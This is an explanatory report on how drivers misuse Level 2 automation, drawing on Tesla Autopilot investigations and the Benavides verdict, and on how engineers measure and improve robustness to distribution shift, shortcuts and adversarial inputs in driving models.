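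Drivers who wrongly expect an automated car to avoid an obstacle can crash even while looking at the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for about 30 minutes before it failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes forward and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to act.

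Drivers also need time to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car at motorway speed, with no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Most people would react faster in an emergency, but these drivers had the advantage of a prompt from the car. At Level 2, the driver often has to notice the problem without one.

All this means that a better system can be more dangerous. The crash rate depends on two quantities multiplied together:

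crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver fails to catch.

Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its alert driver misses 2% of them, resulting in one crash every 50,000 miles. If engineers cut the errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and now misses 30%, there is one crash about every 33,000 miles. These numbers are invented, and the better software might easily outweigh the loss of attention. But a maker can't tell whether it does by measuring the software alone.

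### Autopilot under investigation

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA first investigated it after a fatal crash in 2016 and closed the case without identifying a defect trend. The agency noted that the cars checked for hands on the wheel and that a driver who ignored the alerts could "strike out" and lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

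A second investigation began in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles, and later expanded into EA22002. According to Fortune (2022), the agency found that drivers often had their hands on the wheel, as Autopilot required, but still failed to act. In the crashes with video, they should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It excluded 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot wasn't fully engaged or relevant. The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla struck something in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. In another 145 crashes the car lost grip, and in 111 the driver had accidentally overridden the steering.

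For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. That time was at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten in 19. In 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or didn't brake at all.

These figures don't prove that Autopilot made the drivers inattentive. Distracted drivers of ordinary cars brake late too, and the analysis has no matched group of them for comparison. It also can't show how many attentive drivers caught the same errors. Tesla's data weren't enough to determine the crash rate, because the company mostly received reports of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes set off airbags.

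More tellingly, the drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for attention, so the check had missed whatever distracted them. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier for pairing weak attention checks with a system that drivers could use very freely. It concluded that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do led to foreseeable misuse.

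Tesla filed recall 23V838, covering about 2.03 million cars, in December 2023 after two months of meetings with NHTSA. The remedy, as Teslarati reported it, included more prominent visual alerts, extra checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts installations and doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road.

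NHTSA soon questioned whether Tesla's recall had fixed Autopilot's faults. In April 2024 it opened a follow-up query, RQ24009, citing 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) says that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in the agency's tests, remedied cars with the cabin camera covered began their warnings no differently from unremedied cars. Twenty crashes among two million cars can't show whether the crash rate fell, but the camera test points to a specific weakness in the remedy. NHTSA does not appear to have published a closing decision by late 2026.

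*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings on further fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable supervised system, was listed as engaged. Redactions in the filings make it hard for the public to learn what happened. The term "engaged" can also be misleading, because the driver may have overridden the system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot.

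### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. His foot on the accelerator held the car at 62 mph, above Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that kind of road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

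In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla's share of about $129 million in compensation was roughly $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company, listed the appeal as pending after the July 2026 briefs.

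Tesla (2025) argues that McGee alone caused the crash because he ignored repeated warnings, was speeding and was pressing the accelerator. It contends that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. Tesla also warns that such liability will discourage makers from offering features that help far more people than they embolden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that some of the missing features have drawbacks. Braking for objects outside the lane, for example, could make cars brake for threats that don't exist and cause rear-end collisions. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects mainly to punishing the company when the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

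The case against Tesla is based on what the company knew and allowed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the driver, McGee, had been locked out of Autopilot 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, often less than ten minutes apart. He frequently pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict him. Its manual reserved Autosteer for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane country road.

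McGee's testimony shows why a warning may not be enough, because a driver can know his responsibilities and still rely on the car. McGee accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs and hazards, but he also thought that the car, on Autopilot, would stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla's argument about the state of the art is weaker than it sounds, because General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017 with a camera that monitored the driver and a map that confined the system to certain highways. After the 2016 crash, the NTSB had also recommended limits on use and better attention sensing to six carmakers, including Tesla. It may still be true that no 2019 car had every feature the plaintiffs wanted, or would have stopped at that speed.

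Tesla has a better case on causation. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have accelerated, dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that keeping Autopilot off the road wouldn't have stopped him accelerating. One of them thought the later recall remedy would "probably" have prevented the crash by suspending him from Autopilot beforehand, which is plausible given his 23 strikeouts but impossible to confirm. This single crash is weaker evidence of how Autopilot changes drivers' behaviour than the pattern in EA22002, but it is very strong evidence that the misuse was foreseeable, because Tesla had a log of it.

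The driver's blame also doesn't settle the maker's duty to other people. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that an earlier jury cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, whereas Benavides was the first Autopilot trial in which the victim was a third party. That victim, Benavides Leon, had not clicked through any warnings or accepted any terms.

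Other courts may never rule on these questions, because Tesla has settled most such cases. In September 2026 it settled a lawsuit over a Model S that hit a fire engine in 2023, killing the driver, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026).

### What keeps a driver watching

Tesla's Autopilot long relied on torque sensing, which detects the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. It doesn't measure where the driver is looking, and it can miss a hand on the wheel. In a 2024 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, followed 14 people who drove Teslas for a month. Over about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, they set off 3,858 attention warnings, roughly half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers can also defeat the sensor with a weight on the wheel. Consumer Reports demonstrated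 in 2021 that a Tesla would then drive round a test track with nobody in the driver's seat.

Eye tracking comes closer to measuring attention. A camera, usually with infrared light so that it works at night, follows the driver's head and eyes and triggers a warning after a few seconds of looking away. Some sunglasses interfere with it, and drivers can cover the lens. Manufacturers could prevent driver assistance from engaging when the camera can't detect the driver's face, which would remove the incentive to cover the lens but also shut out some honest users. Even a perfect camera wouldn't have helped the 21 drivers who hit an obstacle they were looking at, because looking at the road is necessary for paying attention but not sufficient.

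Most systems respond to inattention with a message, then a chime, and finally a loss of assistance or a controlled stop. These warnings change behaviour, though not always in the intended way. In the IIHS study, drivers learned to answer the first reminder quickly, so fewer warnings escalated after the first week, but many drivers then went back to what they had been doing. When warnings come at fixed intervals, drivers can learn how long they can ignore the road before the next one.

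Lockout discourages drivers from doing that. It failed with McGee because he could reset it in seconds, so a useful lockout has to last for the rest of the trip. But a long lockout also means that a driver who has just proved inattentive has to drive without assistance. That is probably still the better choice if the assistance made them feel free to look away, but nobody has measured this trade-off well.

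A maker can also use a map and the car's position to limit where a feature works. This would prevent much direct misuse. In 2023 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. Limited-access highways don't have such cross traffic. The Washington Post identified at least eight fatal or serious Autopilot crashes from 2023 and earlier on roads unsuited to the system. Drivers find a map limit harder to defeat than a wheel sensor, but it doesn't prevent inattention on permitted roads. Tesla didn't add a map limit in the recall.

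The name of a driver-assistance system affects what drivers expect it to do. In a 2019 IIHS survey of about 2,000 drivers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with no more than a third for any of four rival names. Tesla's own survey in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, believed the car could drive itself. If the same share held across the two million recalled cars, about 140,000 owners would believe this. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the name was deceptive marketing.

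Giving a driver-assistance system a modest name probably won't fix over-reliance, because experience with the car also shapes what drivers believe it can do. When the IIHS surveyed regular users in 2022, 53% of those with Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of those with Autopilot, even though Super Cruise monitored drivers more strictly. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may make them feel that the car is driving.

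The measures work best together because each covers a different gap. Few carmakers had combined them well by 2024. In March 2024, the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and gave 11 its lowest grade.

### Passengers and bystanders

Driverless cars avoid the problem of driver inattention, but other people can still misuse them, sometimes in ways closer to carelessness. A passenger who leaves a door ajar can strand a driverless taxi, because the car won't move with an open door and has no driver to close it. In early 2026, Waymo was paying delivery couriers in Atlanta to shut the doors. Human taxi drivers had always shut doors that passengers left open, so the task didn't look like part of driving.

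Parents also put unaccompanied children in Waymo's cars, against the company's rules. In 2025, Waymo responded in Phoenix by offering accounts for teenagers aged 14 to 17, with extra support staff and trip updates for parents. Turning a common misuse into a supported use is sometimes safer than trying to enforce a ban, because the company can then plan for a young passenger who needs help.

Bystanders can exploit a driverless car's caution. In 2023 the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, which stopped and waited for staff. The group meant to disable the cars, so this was closer to an attack than to misuse, although it required no technical skill. In 2024 two men in the same city stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car remained stationary. A human driver might have reversed, steered round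 them or sounded the horn.

A car designed to push forward when someone blocks it would endanger every pedestrian it misjudged. Safer options include reversing when the road behind is clear, keeping the doors locked and connecting the passenger to staff who can call the police. Designers have to choose among these before release, because a passenger in trouble has no controls to improvise with.

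## Measuring what changed conditions do to performance

After a development team lists the conditions and misuse it expects, it has to measure how performance changes across them. Much of the difficulty comes from distribution shift, a difference between a model's training or test data and the data it receives in use.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the right answer for it, such as "pedestrian". p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how often each answer is the right one, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is right for a given x. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines three kinds of shift according to which of these quantities changes.

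In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a detector trained on daytime images might be used at night, when the images are darker but the correct label for a person is still "person". A blurred lens or a vibrating camera mount can have a similar effect.

In a label shift, the frequency of each kind of object, p(y), changes, while the way each kind looks, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, pedestrians make up more of the objects ahead of a car outside a stadium after a match, but they look the same as they do elsewhere. Suppose 1 in 10 objects in the training data was a pedestrian, and the model gives a blurry shape a 20% chance of being a pedestrian, or odds of 1:4. If half the objects outside the stadium are pedestrians, the starting odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1. The correct odds for the blurry shape are then nine times higher, 9:4, or about 69%. The model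 would still give 20%, so a car that slows down only above 50% would not slow down.

In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. Most of the United States lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City generally forbids it. The same image of a red light and an empty junction therefore calls for a different action in New York. More training images from places that allow the turn won't help, because their labels are wrong for New York.

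Real changes often combine all three. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ.

Average accuracy can also fall when the model is exactly as good in each condition as before. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of dry scenes and 80% of wet ones. If 5% of scenes are wet, its average accuracy is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 80% = 94.25%.

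If the company moves it to a city where 50% of scenes are wet, the average becomes

0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 80% = 87.5%.

The error rate has more than doubled, from 5.75% to 12.5%, though nobody has touched the model. The change of mix can hide progress too. An improved version with 96% on dry scenes and 83% on wet ones would average 89.5% in the wet city, and would look worse than the old version did in the dry one. (Crash rates from different cities raise the same problem.)

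### Shortcut learning

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a cue that accompanied the right answer in training but has no necessary connection with it. If nearly every pedestrian in the training images is on a crossing, a detector may rely on the painted stripes and miss someone who climbs out of a broken-down car on a freeway. Ordinary test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so they contain the same coincidence and the detector scores well. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb among the shortcuts researchers have found.

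Waterbirds is a standard test of how changed conditions affect performance. Its makers pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds, and in 95% of the training images the bird matches its background. A model could therefore classify 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone. To detect this reliance on the background, researchers divide the images into groups. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of the right answer and the misleading attribute, here the background, which gives four groups, including waterbirds on land.

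Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that ordinary training reaches 57.3% accuracy on the worst-performing group in the Waterbirds dataset. A trained model classifies most images by one shared rule but fits the exceptions individually, so its answers on the exceptions change easily. To find these exceptions without group labels, Kumar altered every training image in the same way and noted which answers changed. Rebalancing the training data using those images raised accuracy on the worst group to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when a person had supplied the group labels.

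Larger models that combine vision and language also seem to use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) retrained two of them, from the Llama and Qwen families, with a growing share of images in which a familiar cue was misleading. The models got better at these images but worse at ordinary ones, which suggests that the cues had contributed to their accuracy on ordinary images.

### Three ways to score the effect

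The simplest measure is the drop in performance. In relative terms it is

relative drop = (ordinary accuracy − shifted accuracy) / ordinary accuracy.

Rain lowers the accuracy of the detector above by 15 percentage points, a relative drop of about 16%. Its error rate quadruples, from 5% to 20%. All three figures are correct, but a company marketing the detector will probably cite the 16% because it sounds less serious than a quadrupled error rate.

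Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. For this detector it is 80%, however rarely it rains. Of the common measures, it comes closest to testing whether a system meets its limit in every stated condition. But someone has to choose the groups, and small groups give unreliable scores. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most of the datasets had only two examples in each minority group, and the scores used to choose between models clearly overstated how well those models did on new data. Chance alone could produce this. A model that guesses has a 25% chance of getting two yes-or-no examples right, so if a team tries 20 such models independently, at least one will almost certainly (99.7%) have a perfect score.

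A third approach is to make the disturbance gradually stronger and plot how performance changes. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls for such curves, broken down by weather and lighting, instead of single scores. Suppose one detector scores 84, 82, 80, 78 and 76% at five increasing levels of fog, and another scores 98, 97, 96, 94 and 15%. Both average 80%, but the second is better for a taxi that never drives in the thickest fog and would be dangerous in a taxi that might.

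### ImageNet-C, WILDS and accuracy on the line

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, was for years the usual test of robustness in image recognition. It applies 15 artificial corruptions, including blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. The test made sense because models then trained on clean photographs. Newer models train on billions of images from the web, many of them already blurred or badly compressed.

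Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar distortions. They designed six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. One large model classified 99.8% of the undistorted images correctly, 88.2% when a checkerboard of light and dark covered them, and 24.6% when patches of unrelated images did. The same model reached 67.4% on the patched images after training on that distortion, so they still contained enough information to classify most of them. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people under laboratory conditions, and the best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. So the newer models are more robust than their predecessors, but a good result on one distortion is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

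Driving researchers use nuScenes-C, a benchmark modeled on ImageNet-C, with 27 corruptions at five severities. The path planner in *GraphWorld* (2026) had an average collision rate of 0.08 on clean data and 0.16 to 0.17 in the benchmark's simulated snow, rain and fog. An earlier planner had rates of 0.30 to 0.36 in the same weather. These tests replay recorded drives, so the planner's choices never affect what happens next.

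WILDS (2021) collected shifts that had occurred naturally. Models trained on satellite photographs from some years face photographs from later ones, and models trained on tissue slides from several hospitals face slides from a new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used parts of WILDS and several other datasets to compare ordinary accuracy with accuracy after a shift. They had more than 3,000 trained models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. On many of the datasets the results lay close to a straight line,

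Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For the satellite photographs, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation between models. Shifted accuracy was usually lower, but improving a model on ordinary data reliably improved it on shifted data too. This was good news for developers, who could apparently get robustness by doing what they were already doing.

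Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions to this trend. Models that scored 95% on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features in the data can reverse the trend, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift.

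Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted data can be a product of averaging. They trained thousands of models and searched the shifted data for subsets of examples on which the models with the best ordinary accuracy tended to be wrong. Such a search will always find some failures, so the result matters only if the failures have something in common. The researchers answer most of this objection. They report that the subsets were coherent in content, and MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* adds that they separated out examples that were simply hard to classify.

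*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks where accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data fall along a neat line leave out the shifts that make shortcuts harmful. *ODP-Bench* (2025) offers related evidence from tests of methods for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data. The methods failed where shortcuts were strong and did much better on subgroups without strong shortcuts. The line still describes many averages fairly well, but it is a poor reason to skip testing at a new hospital or in a new city.

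### Benchmarks from 2026

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict where road users will go. It split about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's public driving data in several ways, each time holding back about 15% of unusual scenes for the final test. Since every split uses the same recordings, differences in data quality can't explain the results. The table gives the average change for five models between familiar and held-back scenes. Final-position error is the distance between the end of the best of six predicted paths and where the road user ended up.

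| Scenes held back | Final-position error | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Crowded scenes, with irrelevant road users deleted | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Scenes with the highest danger scores | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The second row is the oddest, because deleting road users who don't matter should leave a good prediction unchanged.

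Navarro and colleagues also give each model two scores, both built from the ratio of a reference error to the model's own error. They take the geometric mean of the ratios on familiar and held-back scenes, then average over the different error measures:

score = average of √(familiar ratio × held-back ratio).

"Quality" compares a model's error with that of a naive model that knows only the car's own past movement, while "stability" compares it with the model's own error when there is no controlled shift. On final-position error with unusual road layouts, the Wayformer model scored about 2.8 for quality and 0.82 for stability, so it was far more accurate than the naive model but somewhat less accurate than it had been without the shift.

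The rankings on the two scores were almost opposite. A model called AutoBot had the lowest stability. In the dangerous scenes, its rate of predicted collisions rose by 45%, from 2.2% to 3.2%, while Wayformer's rose by 27%, from 5.2% to 6.6%. Choosing between them by relative change alone would favor Wayformer, even though its rate of predicted collisions in those scenes was about twice AutoBot's.

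Held-back scenes can also be easier or harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. The unusual layouts were mostly long, straight roads, and the naive model's error fell by almost 5% on them. The 13% average rise therefore probably understates the effect of unfamiliarity. A fairer comparison would use a second model trained on such roads.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) similarly tests simulated robot arms, which follow instructions such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. It applies 22 shifts in conditions before the task starts and 20 while the robot is working. The 17 control models tested succeeded on 63.8% to 98.5% of ordinary attempts. Success fell to between 33.9% and 71.2% with shifts made beforehand, and to between 35.3% and 81.8% with shifts during the task.

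How well a robot handles a change can depend on whether it happens before the task starts or partway through. One model, LingBot-VA, succeeded 56.7% of the time when the receiving container had moved before the start and 29.2% when it moved partway through. With camera changes, it succeeded 6.3% of the time when the change came before the start and 60.8% when it came partway through. A car can face both kinds of change, since rain may begin before or during a trip.

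Some failures looked like the result of shortcuts. Robots went through the motions of grasping a tin that the researchers had removed, or reached for the place where it usually stood. The paper says this behaviour doesn't prove that the models had memorised their training.

Combining shifts lowered performance even further. A model called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 69.6% of the time under one shift and 94.2% under another, but only 12.5% under both. If the two shifts caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 66% of the time. Four other models also scored between 9% and 13% under both. These rates are close to one in eight, and the benchmark has eight evaluation tasks, so the models may have passed one task and failed the other seven. In that case, the drop could be partly due to how particular tasks were set up. Even so, the result is a good reason to test conditions together.

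All of these tests used recordings or simulation. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested 72 artificial disturbances of camera and lidar data on recordings, and tested those that ran fast enough on a real Volkswagen driving at 20 km/h. For the camera-based steering model, the correlation between error on recordings and failure on the road was 0.56. None of the five worst disturbances on recordings were among the five worst on the road. One image filter that barely changed the steering on recordings led to a collision near the end of the route. On the road, a small steering error moves the car, which changes the next image and can cause a larger error.

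The steering model also completed its route with simulated raindrops at full strength, but failed all three runs with real raindrops. A version trained on disturbed images completed every run. The comparison isn't exact, because the real-rain runs used a longer route on other days, and the study covers only one street and a small model. Still, the results are a reason not to treat simulated rain as a substitute for real rain.

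### Adversarial inputs

Rain doesn't choose the pixels that will confuse a detector most, but an attacker can. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to cause a mistake, and researchers treat it as the worst case within a bound. Let δ be the alteration, ε the largest size allowed, f the model, θ the model's adjustable parameters and L the loss. The developer's problem is then

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

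Madry and colleagues made this minimax formula standard in 2018. The inner part finds the most damaging alteration of each image, and E averages the resulting loss over all images. The outer part minimizes this average by adjusting the model's parameters. The bound often limits the change to each pixel, for example to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

Testers usually cannot compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they run an attack program and count the model's mistakes. This count is only a lower bound, because a better attack may find more. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newly published defences and got past six of them completely and a seventh partly.

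A formal certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no alteration within the bound can change the model's answer. Suppose the score for "stop sign" exceeds the next-highest score by m, and this gap provably can't shrink by more than K per unit of alteration. Then every alteration smaller than m/K leaves the answer unchanged. If m is 0.6 and K is 2, the certificate covers every alteration smaller than 0.3.

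Such a certificate applies to one image and one type of alteration. It doesn't prove that the answer was right, so researchers report "certified accuracy", the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and certified. The certificate usually doesn't cover rain, dirt or a tilted sign, because these change many pixels by more than the bound allows.

The evidence on altered road signs is mixed. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) altered a real stop sign, and a research classifier misread it in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. In 2020 the security company McAfee altered a 35 mph sign so that a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 mph and began to speed up, though a newer version of the camera did not misread it. Wang and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on the sign readers in commercial cars. Some worked every time on a particular car's system, but most did much worse than the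 original results would suggest, so results from single images overstate the danger. One likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory once they have read it, so an attack that hides the sign fails if the car reads it correctly even once.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods. ISO (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, in December 2025.

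Formal methods can prove that a property holds for a whole range of inputs. One technique, abstract interpretation, passes the range through the network step by step. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 1 and 1.2 and b between 0.5 and 0.6, its result must lie between 1.4 and 1.9. If the decision changes only when the result is below 1, this proves that the decision stays the same across the range. The technique can also fail to prove something true. For example, it might treat a − a as anything from −0.2 to 0.2 because it doesn't account for both terms being the same number. These overestimates build up over many layers, which makes large networks hard to verify.

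Statistical methods test a sample of inputs. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 for inputs drawn in the same way. Sampling can cover far more varied conditions than a proof can, and it finds actual failures that engineers can study, but it cannot rule out failures on untested inputs.

The draft of Part 3 requires developers to name the disturbances and set their thresholds before testing, and to test meaningful combinations as well as single disturbances. It also separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, testing with a cheap microphone measures robustness inside the domain, while testing with an Austrian speaker measures robustness outside it. These rules are sensible, and setting thresholds in advance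 is especially useful because it stops developers from choosing limits that the results happen to meet.

Some of the draft's measures are weaker. One measures only the drop in performance, so a detector that is equally bad in all conditions would pass. The draft also suggests that confident predictions are a sign of robustness, but a model that relies on a shortcut can be confident and wrong. It still leaves the developer to choose the thresholds.

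### Conditions that nobody listed

A model can score perfectly on a list of corruptions and still get every image wrong when the corruption isn't on the list. Li and colleagues' model lost less than 12 points to the checkerboard but 75 to the patches, and a tester who had tried only the checkerboard would have had no reason to expect the larger loss.

To get a guarantee, the tester needs an assumption that connects the new conditions to the old ones. Miller and colleagues describe a classical result of this kind,

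|accuracy on D − accuracy on D′| ≤ d(D, D′),

where D and D′ are the old and new distributions and d measures the distance between them. One such measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same event. When the share of wet scenes rises from 5% to 50% and nothing else changes, that distance is 0.45, so accuracy can change by at most 45 points. The actual fall in the earlier example was 6.75. If the car then meets snow for the first time, and no snowy image resembles anything in the old data, the distance is 1 and the formula allows any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

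## Building a system that tolerates change

A team that knows where its system performs poorly can change the training data, the training method, the model it starts from or the sensors. Each change relies on an assumption about how future conditions will resemble the ones the team prepared for.

### Finding and making rare examples

A model can't learn much from an event that appears only twice in its training data, so teams usually start by looking for more examples. Suppose a mattress falls off a car roof once per million miles of driving. A test fleet that covers 10,000 miles a day would encounter this about every 100 days, while a million customers' cars driving 30 miles a day each would encounter it 30 times a day.

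The cars can't upload everything, so engineers write triggers, small programs that save a clip when, for example, the driver brakes hard or two sensors disagree. The team labels the clips, retrains the model, sends it back to the cars and repeats the process. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in 2021 that the company had used 221 triggers to collect a million ten-second clips for its vision system.

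Most of the data a trigger saves is useless. If a trigger catches 80% of the falling mattresses but also fires wrongly once every 10,000 miles, the large fleet would upload 24 real events and 3,000 false alarms a day. Triggers also miss hazards that neither the software nor the driver reacted to. A training set full of rare events makes a model overestimate how common they are. This is a label shift that the team itself introduced, so the team has to correct the model's predicted odds afterwards.

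Teams also collect data deliberately, by driving in a rainy city or staging breakdowns on a closed track. They simulate events that are too dangerous to stage. Engineers can build a scene by hand, as in a video game, or reconstruct a recorded drive in 3D and render it again with the car on a different path.

Choosing simulated scenes carefully can matter more than having a lot of them. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, sorted driving scenes into 64 clusters, tested a planner on each and looked for simulated scenes similar to its failures. They ranked each simulated scene by

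priority = (1 + predicted gain for the cluster) × (1 − planner's score on the failed scene) × similarity.

A scene with a predicted gain of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.9 to one on which the planner scored 0.2 gets a priority of 1.08. If the planner had scored 0.9, the priority would be about 0.14. The method therefore spends most of the budget on scenes like those the planner handled poorly.

The planner's training data started with 85,000 real scenes. Adding 100,000 selected simulated scenes raised its score on a test of real scenes from 81.5 to 84.5, about the same as adding 237,000 unselected ones (84.4). On a harder test, the selected scenes raised the score from 24.4 to 33.3, compared with 30.2 for the unselected scenes. Most scenes in the harder test were themselves simulated, so part of that gain may come from training on images that look similar. In the simulated part of the test, one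 measure of comfort fell from 70.6 to 46.9. Ruan and colleagues did not test the planner on roads.

### World models and results on real roads

A driving world model is a neural network that predicts what the car's sensors will record next, given the scene so far and, usually, the car's actions. It can generate events that nobody has recorded. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced one that produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a similar model that feeds generated video to Xiaomi's driving software and responds to the software's actions. *HelloWorld* (2026) presents another, with seven cameras and lidar, and evaluates it on image quality, control and speed.

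None of these three publications reports that a car drove better on real roads because of the generated scenes. Waymo could simulate a flooded street in February, yet one of its cars was swept into a creek in April, so being able to simulate a hazard doesn't guarantee that the car will handle it.

Some evidence suggests that generated images are realistic enough to be useful. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a planner made nearly the same plans from a world model's versions of recorded frames as from the originals. The plans' end points, four seconds ahead, differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed on 99% of frames. This is a good result for recorded scenes, but it can't show whether the model's tornadoes are realistic.

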